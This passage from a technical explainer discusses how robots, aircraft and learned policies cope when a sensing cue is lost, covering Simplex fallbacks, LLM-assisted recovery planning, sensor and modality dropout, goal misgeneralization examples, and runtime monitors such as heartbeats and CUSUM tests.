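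The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that those crews had rarely used the procedure either. Some found it hard to choose a procedure among so many warnings. Others were sure the speeds were wrong, so they thought a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed did not apply. The loss of airspeed readings was survivable, since these crews lived to report it. But their reports also showed that the fallback did not suit how crews behaved, and the system for learning from incidents had not corrected this before the accident.

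The stall warning also relied on the lost cue. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the aircraft treated its measurements of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. This happened during the stall, just after the captain returned. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right direction, the measurements became valid again and the alarm resumed. A pilot who trusted the alarm could have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

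The autopilot disconnected at a moment when it was very hard for the copilots to take over. The ground collision system transfers control from a pilot to a simple manoeuvre that is ready to start, but here control passed from an automatic system to two surprised people who first had to work out what had failed. A level 3 car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after requesting that the driver take over, but the copilots had no such transition period.

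An automatic fallback could have held the recent pitch and thrust while the crew diagnosed the fault. The aircraft had been flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and the incorrect speed readings lasted at most 61 seconds on any display. The fallback would probably have worked for that long, although it would need limits for severe turbulence or a longer loss. The designers had foreseen this fault and written a procedure for it, so there was less reason to hand control to people than there would be with an unforeseen problem.

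More broadly, the BEA concluded that the safety model relied on the crew as the backup and assumed that pilots would first stabilise the aircraft and then identify the correct procedure. Surprise made both steps fail, because the crew's initial loss of control also kept them from understanding what was wrong.

### Keeping a recovery option open during the diagnosis

Simplex works best when safety depends on distances, speeds and angles. A monitor that checks only a drone's movement would not detect a problem if the drone made a controlled landing on a burning roof. Recognising the danger requires a broader understanding of the scene. A large language model can provide some of that, but it may take seconds to answer while the drone keeps moving.

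*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes AESOP, a system in which a fast detector compares the scene with the robot's past experience and flags anything unfamiliar. A slower language model then decides whether it is dangerous and, if so, which recovery plan to use. While the model is deciding, the robot takes only paths from which it can still carry out its recovery plans.

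To do this, the robot plans a path to each available recovery region, such as an empty field or a car park. Let *K* be the longest time the language model can take, in time steps. The planner requires all the recovery paths to use identical commands for the first *K* steps:

*u*ᵢ(*t* + *k*) = *u*ⱼ(*t* + *k*) for every pair of recovery options *i* and *j*, and for *k* = 0, …, *K*.

The paths may separate only after the wait, so the drone can still take whichever option the model chooses. The drone usually slows down while it waits, because this can keep more options within reach. If the model judges the anomaly harmless, the drone resumes its task.

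The researchers proved that the robot reaches the chosen recovery region within a fixed time of the alarm if at least one recovery was possible at the start, the model responds within *K* steps and the description of the robot's motion is correct. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP reached the region every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but didn't account for the model's delay did so in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning only after it detected a danger did so in 15%.

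The 100% figure measures how often the drone reached the region the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate text-based test, the best model, GPT-4 reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. At that rate, even a drone with a perfect planner would have continued through about one in nine dangerous anomalies.

The language model can also take much longer to answer than the 1.5 seconds the simulation allowed within a four-second plan. When the team timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step from a drone's computer, it took almost 19 seconds on average. At the simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would fly 47 metres in that time, instead of less than four. Today's models are much more capable, but a designer still needs a reliable upper limit on the response time. If the model runs in a data centre,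 it also needs a network connection, which may be the cue that has vanished.

Members of the same Stanford group later built FORTRESS, a system that does most of the slow work before an emergency (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). During normal operation, it looks for places to land or stop and stores their locations. It also asks a language model to list the kinds of danger the robot might meet, such as high temperatures or injury to a worker. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot only has to check its surroundings against the list and plan a path.

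| Step on the drone | Average time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | 5.8 s | In advance |
| List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | In advance |
| Check whether a place is dangerous | 0.01 s | After the alarm |
| Plan a safe path | 1.3 s | After the alarm |

This also improves on AESOP's fixed recovery regions, which could send a drone to a car park full of people. In simulation, FORTRESS produced successful plans more often than a planner based on AESOP. But a stored landing place is also a cue that can become outdated. A roof that was empty a minute ago may now have someone on it, so the system has to check the area again as it plans its path.

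FORTRESS's accuracy results are promising but uneven. In tests with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, its best version detected 82% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. A reasoning model that judged each scene directly detected all the dangerous scenes but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. The text-analysis model that gave FORTRESS its best result on simulated boat data did noticeably worse in the robot tests than the best model there.

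The drone in the hardware tests got its position from motion-capture sensors in the test area, so the experiment shows how quickly a robot can respond to a strange scene but doesn't test the loss of position data. Engineers still have to write the general fallback strategies. The stored destinations also don't move, so the system can't yet plan to merge into moving traffic.

### Switching back and forth

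A system near its threshold may switch back and forth repeatedly. The warehouse robot brakes at 5.1 metres until it is slow enough for the advanced controller to take over safely. That controller speeds the robot up again, so it moves towards the shelf in jerks. The effect is worse in some systems, because rapid switching between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable alone.

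ASTM tells designers to prevent this *chattering*. They can require a minimum time under the trusted controller, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does, so that the system settles before switching back. A minimum that is too short may not stop the chattering, but a long one keeps the machine in its basic mode even after a brief dropout. It also helps to set a stricter threshold for returning to normal operation than for leaving it.

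People have trouble with intermittent cues too. On flight 447, the guidance bars that suggest control movements to the pilot disappeared and came back several times, changing mode as they did so. The BEA thought the bars might have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. If the bars had stayed off until the crew restored them, the pilots would have had less information but also one less source of confusion.

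### Losing the fallback along with the cue

The Simplex guarantee holds only while the trusted controller and the decision module keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Separate hardware can prevent this, but it doesn't help if both controllers use the same failed sensor.

ASTM allows recovery functions to use only data that has passed the input manager's checks, such as comparing several sensors and testing whether their readings are consistent. These checks are much weaker when one cause affects every copy of a sensor, as when ice disrupted all three of flight 447's airspeed measurements within about a minute. Three blocked probes could even give the same wrong speed. The fallback therefore needs a different kind of cue, such as pitch and thrust for an airliner or radar for a car whose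 cameras have failed.

### Too much caution

Every safety margin makes the fallback start earlier. With six metres of clear floor ahead, the warehouse robot could travel at about 3.3 metres per second if its designers assumed a dry floor, but only 2.3 if they always assumed a wet one. It would be almost a third slower all year because the floor might be wet on a few days.

False alarms are another drawback. At the threshold used in AESOP's text-based tests, the detector flagged about 5% of normal observations as unusual. The detector can run 20 times a second, so if successive observations were independent, it would raise a false alarm about once a second. Real observations resemble the ones just before them, so the alarms would come in clusters, but a drone could still spend much of its flight slowing down. ASTM leaves designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate for each system.

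Better estimates of which states are recoverable can make the switching rule less cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of this rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the trusted controller can recover. Its method constructs safe regions to suit the context while the system runs. A warehouse robot could similarly measure the floor's grip and adjust its switching distance. But that measurement would be another cue that could fail, and without it the robot should assume the floor is wet.

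## Why do learned policies depend on one cue, and can training reduce that dependence?

Many robots and vehicles use policies trained from examples or by trial and error. Training favours policies that act well in the situations it includes. If a cue predicts the right action in all of them, a policy that depends entirely on the cue scores as well as one that could also act well without it. The weakness appears only under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those the policy now meets.

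*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of two versions of the same neural network that both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Training can produce either one, depending on the method's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from. A designer can't tell from the training score which version they have.

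### Copying the brake light

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the main problem with this method using two driving policies. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the human's recorded braking well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

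This is *causal confusion*, in which the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes it to a hidden common cause. The hazard on the road made the driver brake, and the braking turned on the light.

A policy that depends on one cue can still score well in training. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes during one stretch of 50. A policy that repeats whatever the driver did a moment earlier is wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it ends. It is 99.8% accurate, but it would never start braking on its own.

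The brake light is only an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some policies the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. These policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as policies without the extra input, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but it played worse. Testing only on such recordings would therefore have favoured the policy that played worse.

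Their remedy first trains one policy on many random subsets of the inputs. The policy then attempts the task with different subsets, and they estimate from its scores which inputs to keep. They estimate each input's contribution instead of trying every subset, because the 30 inputs they used for Pong have more than a billion subsets. On the control tasks, the estimate took tens of attempts.

Hiding inputs at random during training, without the second stage, helped less and improved only one of the three Atari games. This is probably because the misleading number was back on the screen during play, so the policy could use it again. Random hiding prepares a policy for a cue vanishing, which is a different problem from a misleading cue staying visible.

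### Running past the coin

*Reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward, has a similar weakness. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

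In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be worse than losing those skills, because an agent that still avoids obstacles well can travel much further in the wrong direction.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A little variation was not enough when the same team trained an agent to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that a few unusual examples will fix every dependence.

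In another game, from Shah and colleagues, the condition that makes a learned rule useful disappears. An agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and switched to apples.

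An agent may also be able to learn from the new situations. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without reward information from those levels, and went for the coin. This still requires examples of the change before the agent has to act on its own.

### Hiding sensors during training

If training never removes a cue, an obvious remedy is to remove it deliberately. *Modality dropout* hides one kind of input, such as vision, at random during training so that a policy learns to act without it. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, applied a version called Sensor Dropout to a simulated racing car. The car had a camera, a laser rangefinder and a set of physical measurements such as speed and position. The method works as follows:

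1. Choose a random combination of sensors to keep.
2. Set the features from the other sensors to zero.
3. Scale up the remaining features to compensate.
4. Compute the action and update the policy as usual.

With *M* sensors there are 2*ᴹ* − 1 combinations that keep at least one, so the car, which had three sensors, had seven. If all seven are equally likely, each sensor is available 57% of the time.

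The scaling keeps the total signal to the rest of the network roughly constant. If sensor *i* supplies *K*ᵢ features, the factor is

*α* = (sum of *K*ᵢ over all sensors) / (sum of *K*ᵢ over the sensors kept).

For example, if three sensors supply 10, 20 and 70 features and the third is missing, the policy multiplies the remaining 30 features by 100/30, or about 3.3.

A policy trained this way can act on any combination, but different combinations may lead to different actions. The car could then jerk when a sensor fails. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, a penalty for disagreement:

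*L*ₐᵤₓ = *λ* Σᵢ (*μ*_c(*s*ᵢ) − *μ*\*(*s*ᵢ))².

Here *μ*_c(*s*ᵢ) is the action the policy chooses in situation *s*ᵢ with sensor combination *c*, *μ*\*(*s*ᵢ) is the action from the combination that currently looks best, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With one learning algorithm, the variance in steering between combinations fell from 0.118 without dropout to 0.082 with it, and to 0.014 with the extra loss. With another algorithm, dropout alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction, lowering the variance from 0.333 to 0.030.

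The comparison policy was a set of separate single-sensor policies with a controller that chose between them. Mild sensor noise cut its score by 52% and the Sensor Dropout policy's score by 10%. The Sensor Dropout policy could also drive with both the camera and the laser blocked, but it still had physical measurements that included the car's position relative to the centre of the track, and there were no obstacles or other cars.

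Dropout can teach a policy to make better use of the inputs it still has, but can't recover information that only the missing cue provided. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be 10 centimetres to the left or right of a robot's hand, and only the camera shows which. If training hides the camera image and penalises squared error, the policy minimises its average penalty by reaching for the midpoint, where there is no cup.

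Researchers now also hide inputs when they train *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SCAP* (2026) randomly masks both vision and language during early training, because the training data otherwise leads policies to act on the image and neglect the instruction.

### Hiding the input that matters most

Random dropout hides each sensor equally often, however much the policy relies on it. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) instead hide whichever input the policy currently depends on most. Their two-armed robot learns from 100 human demonstrations per task. Its inputs are images from three cameras, a written instruction and the electric currents in its motors, which reflect contact with objects.

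They estimate dependence from *attention*, the weights with which the network combines small pieces of its input, called *tokens*. For each modality *m*, the dependence is

*p*_m = (attention to the tokens of *m*) / (attention to all tokens),

averaged over the layers of the part of the network that produces actions. The three values add up to 1. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Take the modality with the largest *p*_m in the previous step.
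2. In each training example, hide all of that modality's tokens with probability *ρ*.
3. Compute the actions and the new values of *p*_m.
4. Update the policy to match the human's actions more closely and to spread its attention more evenly.

The last part uses the entropy *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*_m log *p*_m, which is largest when the three values are equal. The full loss is *L* = *L*ₜₐₛₖ − *λH*(*p*), with *λ* = 0.001. The hiding probability *ρ* starts at zero, reaches 0.6 after 60,000 of the 300,000 steps, and falls back to zero over the last 60,000.

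The team tested the robot with working cameras and with intermittent vision loss. In the vision-loss trials, the robot had a 10% chance of receiving no images each time it planned a short sequence of actions. The table gives successes out of five.

| Task | Ordinary training, normal | Ordinary training, vision loss | Targeted dropout, normal | Targeted dropout, vision loss | Random dropout, normal |
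|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

Random dropout did so badly with working cameras that the team didn't test it under vision loss. The targeted policy also moved more smoothly than the one with ordinary training. When it switched to a sequence planned without images, its commands jumped 2.3 times as much as usual on average, compared with 3.1 times for ordinary training.

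### What five trials per condition can support

The overall difference under vision loss is unlikely to be luck. If both policies were equally good and the trials were independent, a gap at least as large as 15 successes against 2, in the same direction, would occur about once in 5,000 experiments. But nine of the 13 extra successes came from the bottle and the plug, so the result is weaker evidence about robot tasks in general.

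Results for single tasks are much weaker evidence. A robot that closes a zipper 45% of the time on average would fail all five attempts in about one experiment in 20. The improvement from three successes to five on the plug task when the cameras cut out is almost certainly chance, and Shikada and colleagues do not attribute it to the vision loss. They also evaluated only the final version of each policy, so the trials don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

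It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Unlike the targeted policy, the random-dropout policy chose its dropout target at random and had no entropy term. In the targeted policy, the entropy term alone had already balanced attention before any dropout began, with 37% on vision. The random-dropout policy ended training with 95% of its attention on vision. The team plans to separate the two effects in future work, which would require training one policy with only the entropy term and another with only targeted dropout.

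Attention is an imperfect measure of dependence too. The team measures it after the network has mixed vision and language, so some of the "language" tokens carry visual information. The loss also directly rewards even attention, so even attention by itself is weak evidence that the policy can manage without its cameras, and the trials with missing images are better evidence.

Those trials tested brief interruptions. With an independent 10% chance of loss each time, only one loss in ten continues into the next sequence of actions. Permanent camera failure is a harder test, and *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for it. The benchmark lets a policy complete a simulated kitchen task, then reruns the same scene and cuts off some or all cameras 30%, 45% or 60% of the way through. Losing the single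 camera on the robot's wrist could harm performance more than losing both cameras with a wider view.

The MINT method trains the policy with missing views, then tries to replace missing views with predicted images. When the wide views are missing, a model predicts them together with the wrist view. The wrist camera still works, so MINT can compare the predicted wrist view with the real one. If the two differ too much, MINT discards the predicted views for the rest of the task, and the policy continues on its remaining inputs. MINT recovered part of the lost success for every group of cameras.

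### Walking without sight

Vision lets a walking robot prepare for a step before touching it, but snow, tall grass and reflections can mislead the robot. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to weigh its view of the terrain against what it senses through its joints, body and feet.

A teacher policy first learned in simulation with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions from imperfect sensor data and to reconstruct the real terrain. The terrain map had ordinary noise in 60% of the training episodes, large offsets in 30%, and too much noise to be useful in 10%.

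The student combines its senses through a learned gate:

*b* = *g*(*b*′) + *α* ⊙ *l*.

Here *b*′ is a first estimate from all the senses and the robot's memory, *l* contains the visual features, and *b* is the estimate the robot acts on. The gate *α* has a value between 0 and 1 for each visual feature. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its gate value, so a value near 0 suppresses that feature.

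When the researchers covered its sensors, ANYmal bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate of the ground and climbed. It landed hard on the way down but kept its balance. It also recovered from a misleading cue when it prepared to step on a foam block that looked solid, then corrected its estimate as its foot sank in. Vision was still valuable, because ANYmal walked at 1.2 metres per second with it, while an earlier controller without vision reached 0.6.

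Correction by touch works only if the robot can survive the first contact. Miki and colleagues warn that near a narrow cliff, where the map has a gap, the policy acts as if the ground continues, and the robot might step off. They suggest estimating the uncertainty explicitly so that the robot could probe the ground with its foot when uncertainty is high.

In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take up part of that suggestion. Their four-legged robot estimates how uncertain its visual features are and stops using vision when they seem unreliable. They also trained its teacher policy with vision masked. In simulation, they tested three versions under severe visual corruption on rough ground, slopes and stairs.

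| Version | Success across five terrains |
|---|---|
| No masking in the teacher's training | 0% on all |
| Masking, but no uncertainty estimate or gate | 73% to 96% |
| Masking, uncertainty estimate and gate | 95% to 100% |

Most of the gain came from practising without vision. The detector added a smaller but useful improvement, and it would have been little help to a robot that had never learned to walk blind.

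Researchers disagree about how abruptly to switch. PROOF uses all of the visual features or none, because its policy never trained on anything in between. To prevent the chattering described in section 5, its gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8. *VB-Com* (2025) similarly switches a humanoid to a separate blind policy when poor perception disrupts its walking. *CAP* (2026) instead blends the senses continuously, arguing that an abrupt switch discards a partly corrupted image that the robot could still use. Blending seems better for a dirty lens, but a hard switch gives a wrong image less chance to influence the robot's steps.

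### A demonstrator that disappears

Sometimes the lost cue is another agent. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. The agent doesn't know the right order, which changes from task to task. With five spheres, a random guess is right one time in 12, so following an expert that knows the order is much easier.

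An agent that only follows is lost when the expert leaves. The researchers therefore made the expert vanish and reappear at random during training, which they call *expert dropout*. To measure what the agent learns, they compare its score with the expert present throughout (*A*_full), for the first half (*A*_half) and not at all (*A*_solo), relative to the expert's own score *E*:

*CT* = ½(*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½(*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*.

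A perfect follower with no memory scores *E*, *E*/2 and 0, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the whole route scores close to 1, and an agent that ignores the expert scores about 0.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (*Nature Communications*, 2023) reports that agents trained without expert dropout learned faster but could not continue without the expert. Those trained with it continued from memory for several times as long as the expert's demonstration. The Waymo car in section 1 needed this kind of memory when something blocked its view of a police officer.

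However, when the expert demonstrated an incorrect route and left, the agent repeated that route too. Shah and colleagues tested the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent had learned to cope with a missing expert, but it kept following the anti-expert and losing points, even though it could observe its own score.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mix of experts, including careless ones and some with different goals. The agent might then learn which experts to copy and when to explore for itself. They did not test this hypothesis.

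### Finishing the task or giving it up

A system that loses a cue may need to carry on without it or detect that it should stop. A policy can be excellent at one and unable to do the other, though researchers often call both robustness.

| Method | Does it train the policy to continue? | Does it train the policy to give up? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor Dropout | Yes, with any remaining combination of sensors | No |
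| Targeted Modality Dropout | Yes, tested through brief losses | No |
| MINT | Yes, through lasting losses | No, it discards bad predictions but keeps acting |
| ANYmal's gated controller | Yes, by touch and joint sensing | Slightly, at steps it can see are too high |
| PROOF | Yes, by body sensing | No, it rejects the image but keeps walking |
| Expert dropout | Yes, from memory | No |

In imitation learning, a human who can see everything picks up a bottle, and training then hides the images but keeps the same movement as the target. The policy therefore learns to respond to losing its cameras by doing what a person with full sight would have done. If no demonstrator ever stops because they can't see, the policy has no example of stopping to copy.

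The tests have the same bias. Jiang and colleagues score a policy by how many of its earlier successes it repeats after the cameras fail. A robot that puts down a knife and waits scores the same as one that swings it blindly, because neither completes the task.

Reinforcement learning could teach a policy to stop, if the reward made stopping worthwhile. The trade-off is the one in section 1. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point and stopping earns 0, and a policy that continues without the cue succeeds 80% of the time but otherwise causes damage. It should continue if the penalty for damage is 1 point but stop if the penalty is 10. The policy can learn this only if training includes cases where losing the cue makes the task dangerous, and gives it a way to stop safely.

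The ANYmal robot, for example, hesitated when it approached steps higher than 32 centimetres. Nobody had programmed that limit; the robot learned it because training penalised such steps. But it detected these steps by sight, so a robot without vision would have no warning.

PROOF's evaluation also leaves out this decision. Wang and colleagues excluded gaps and high platforms from the tests with severe corruption because a robot that can't see can't prepare for them. That is a fair test of blind walking, but on a real course, a robot that keeps walking after losing its camera may walk into the gap it was about to jump.

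### Costs, objections and replies

Training for cue loss can weaken normal performance, though it doesn't always. Liu and colleagues found slightly lower final scores with Sensor Dropout. The targeted policy closed no zippers, perhaps because precise gripping needs vision, but its total with working cameras was about the same as that of ordinary training. Whether a drop in normal performance is worthwhile depends partly on how often the cue is lost. For example, if dropout lowers normal success from 95% to 92% but raises success during a camera failure from 10% to 70%, it improves the overall success rate only when cameras fail in more than about 5% of tasks. Dropout could still be worthwhile for rarer failures if they can injure someone.

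A more serious objection is that engineers can hide only the inputs they think to hide during training. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that a policy made robust to visual disturbances was not robust to other kinds. Noise in the robot's actions did the most damage, and at 5% of the maximum it made one leading model fail completely. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that existing methods need further training for each new pattern of missing inputs.

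Some of this robustness carries over to new conditions. PROOF's gate also rejected stripes and reflection-like patches that were absent from its training. *KiVi* (2025) keeps vision and body sensing separate inside the network, and its robot walked cautiously but steadily with its camera covered. However, these tests all involved degraded images, so they give little reason to expect that the same policy would cope with a slipping joint sensor or an outdated instruction.

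*RAPID* (2026) points out that many dropout methods also assume the system already knows which sensor has failed. Sensor Dropout, for example, needs this information to calculate its scaling factor. RAPID's hardware platform detects when a sensor is unplugged from its USB port and signals this directly to the policy. This works well for an unplugged camera, but it would miss a camera that freezes while still connected.

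The main safety objection is that a robust policy may keep going when it should stop. If the policy carries on smoothly after its camera fails, the fault can go unnoticed until the system reaches something it can't handle, whereas an immediate, visible failure would attract attention. Liu's and Shikada's teams both count smoother movement after a loss as an improvement, but it makes the fault harder for a bystander to notice. An engineer can reduce this risk by having the system report every loss, even when the policy copes with it.

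Training without the cue is still useful for machines that can't simply switch off, such as the walking robots in section 5, because it can give them enough control to carry out their fallback. The designer can then use the robust policy to reach a safe state, and have a separate monitor detect that the cue has failed and decide whether to abandon the task.

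## How can a system detect that a learned rule no longer applies?

Even a policy that works well without a cue needs a separate *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the running system and raises an alarm when its inputs or behaviour look unsafe or unfamiliar. The simplest monitors check whether data arrives, how old it is and whether it is plausible. They catch most absent and stale cues but rarely detect that a cue's meaning has changed.

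### Timeouts, limits and sensor agreement

A *timeout* raises an alarm when an expected message hasn't arrived within a set time. Many components send a *heartbeat*, a short message at regular intervals, even when they have nothing to report, so that a missing message indicates a fault.

Waiting a little longer can prevent most false alarms. Suppose a sensor sends ten heartbeats a second and its radio link loses 1% of them at random. A monitor that reacts to two missing heartbeats in a row raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. One that waits for three does so about every 28 hours, and one that waits for four about every 117 days. Each extra heartbeat delays detection by only a tenth of a second. Real links often lose messages in bursts, so a designer needs to measure the losses before choosing how many missing heartbeats should trigger an alarm.

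A heartbeat shows only that the component sending it is running. Camera software can keep sending heartbeats while it delivers the same image over and over. The monitor can catch this by checking each image's timestamp, provided the timestamp comes from the sensor and not from the software that passes the image on. It can also compare successive images, because a working camera's noise makes two identical ones very unlikely.

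A *plausibility limit* rejects values that are physically impossible. A car travelling at 30 metres per second can't move 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so a position that jumps that far must be wrong. The limit doesn't catch a position that drifts by a few centimetres at a time.

Comparing independent sensors can reveal drift. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. With three, the system can usually follow the two that agree, unless one cause has affected several of them, as ice did on Air France flight 447.

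| Check | Absent cue | Stale cue | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or heartbeat | Yes | Only if it uses the age of the measurement | No |
| Plausibility limit | If the fault produces an impossible value | If the value stays fixed while the system moves | No |
| Agreement between sensors | Yes | Yes, once the sources differ enough | Only if another source bears on the rule, such as a cone detector |

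Sensor readings never match exactly, so the monitor needs a tolerance. If two position estimates each have a typical error of one metre, they typically differ by about 1.4 metres. An alarm set at three times that, or 4.2 metres, would go off falsely in 0.27% of checks. At ten independent checks a second, that is one false alarm every 37 seconds on average. A wider tolerance would reduce the false alarms but hide smaller faults.

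### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can do better by combining several readings. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)]).

Here *x*ₜ is the latest reading, *p*₀ is its probability density under normal conditions and *p*₁ is its density after the change. The logarithm is positive when the reading is more likely under *p*₁ than *p*₀, and negative when it is less likely. The monitor raises an alarm when the total *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. The total is kept from falling below zero because a long normal period would otherwise build up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

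Suppose the readings are differences between two sensors, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 0 before a fault and 1 after it. If the readings are normally distributed, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio simplifies to *x*ₜ − 0.5. In this invented sequence, the fault begins at reading 6.

| Reading | *x*ₜ | *x*ₜ − 0.5 | *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
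| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives a false alarm at reading 3. A threshold of 2 gives a correct alarm at reading 8, the third faulty reading, and a threshold of 4 delays the alarm until the sixth faulty reading. No single reading would have been convincing evidence of a fault, since even the largest is less than two standard deviations from normal.

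Over many such sequences, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold *h* | Readings needed to detect the fault | Readings between false alarms | Time between false alarms at 10 readings a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 39 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | 340 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 16 | 19,000 | 32 minutes |

Raising the threshold by 1 adds about two readings to the delay but nearly triples the time between false alarms. A designer can therefore make false alarms rare if the system can wait a second or two.

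The test needs a statistical description of the readings before and after the change. Engineers can often provide one for a drifting sensor, but not easily for a camera image, which contains millions of numbers and can become misleading in many ways. For a learned policy, they first have to reduce the image, or the policy's response to it, to a single score.

### Why a network's own confidence is a poor signal

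The most obvious score is the network's confidence in its output. A network that classifies images usually gives a probability for each class it has learned. These probabilities must add up to 1, so the network still divides the full probability among those classes when an image belongs to none of them.

A network's confidence can rise as images become less like those it was trained on. Suppose a simple network computes a number *d* in proportion to the strength of one feature in an image, then converts it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that a lane is open. For an ordinary road with *d* = 4, the confidence is 98%. For an image unlike any in training, where the same feature is twice as strong, *d* is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%.

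*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of signal on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that produces robot movements as a series of tokens with probabilities. The robot attempted simulated household tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. The paper measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs that a detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%. Four detectors based on the model's token probabilities scored between 49% and 53%.

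Other detectors measure how unfamiliar something is, and they can look in three places. The first is the input. In *random network distillation*, engineers create a network *g* with random weights and train another network *f* to copy its output on familiar observations. The score for a new observation *O* is

*s*(*O*) = ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖.

The two networks agree on observations like those in training and tend to differ on others.

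A detector can also examine the policy's internal states, the numbers its network computes between input and output. It may measure their distance from the states in earlier runs, or use a small classifier trained on successful and failed runs.

Finally, a detector can examine the planned actions. Many robot policies can produce several plans for the same situation, and disagreement between them may be a warning, but plans can also differ because more than one would work, as when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure *entropy*, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups, however far apart. The entropy is ln 2 (about 0.69) if half the plans go left and half go right, and ln 10 (about 2.3) if they spread evenly over ten directions.

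### Setting the threshold from successful runs

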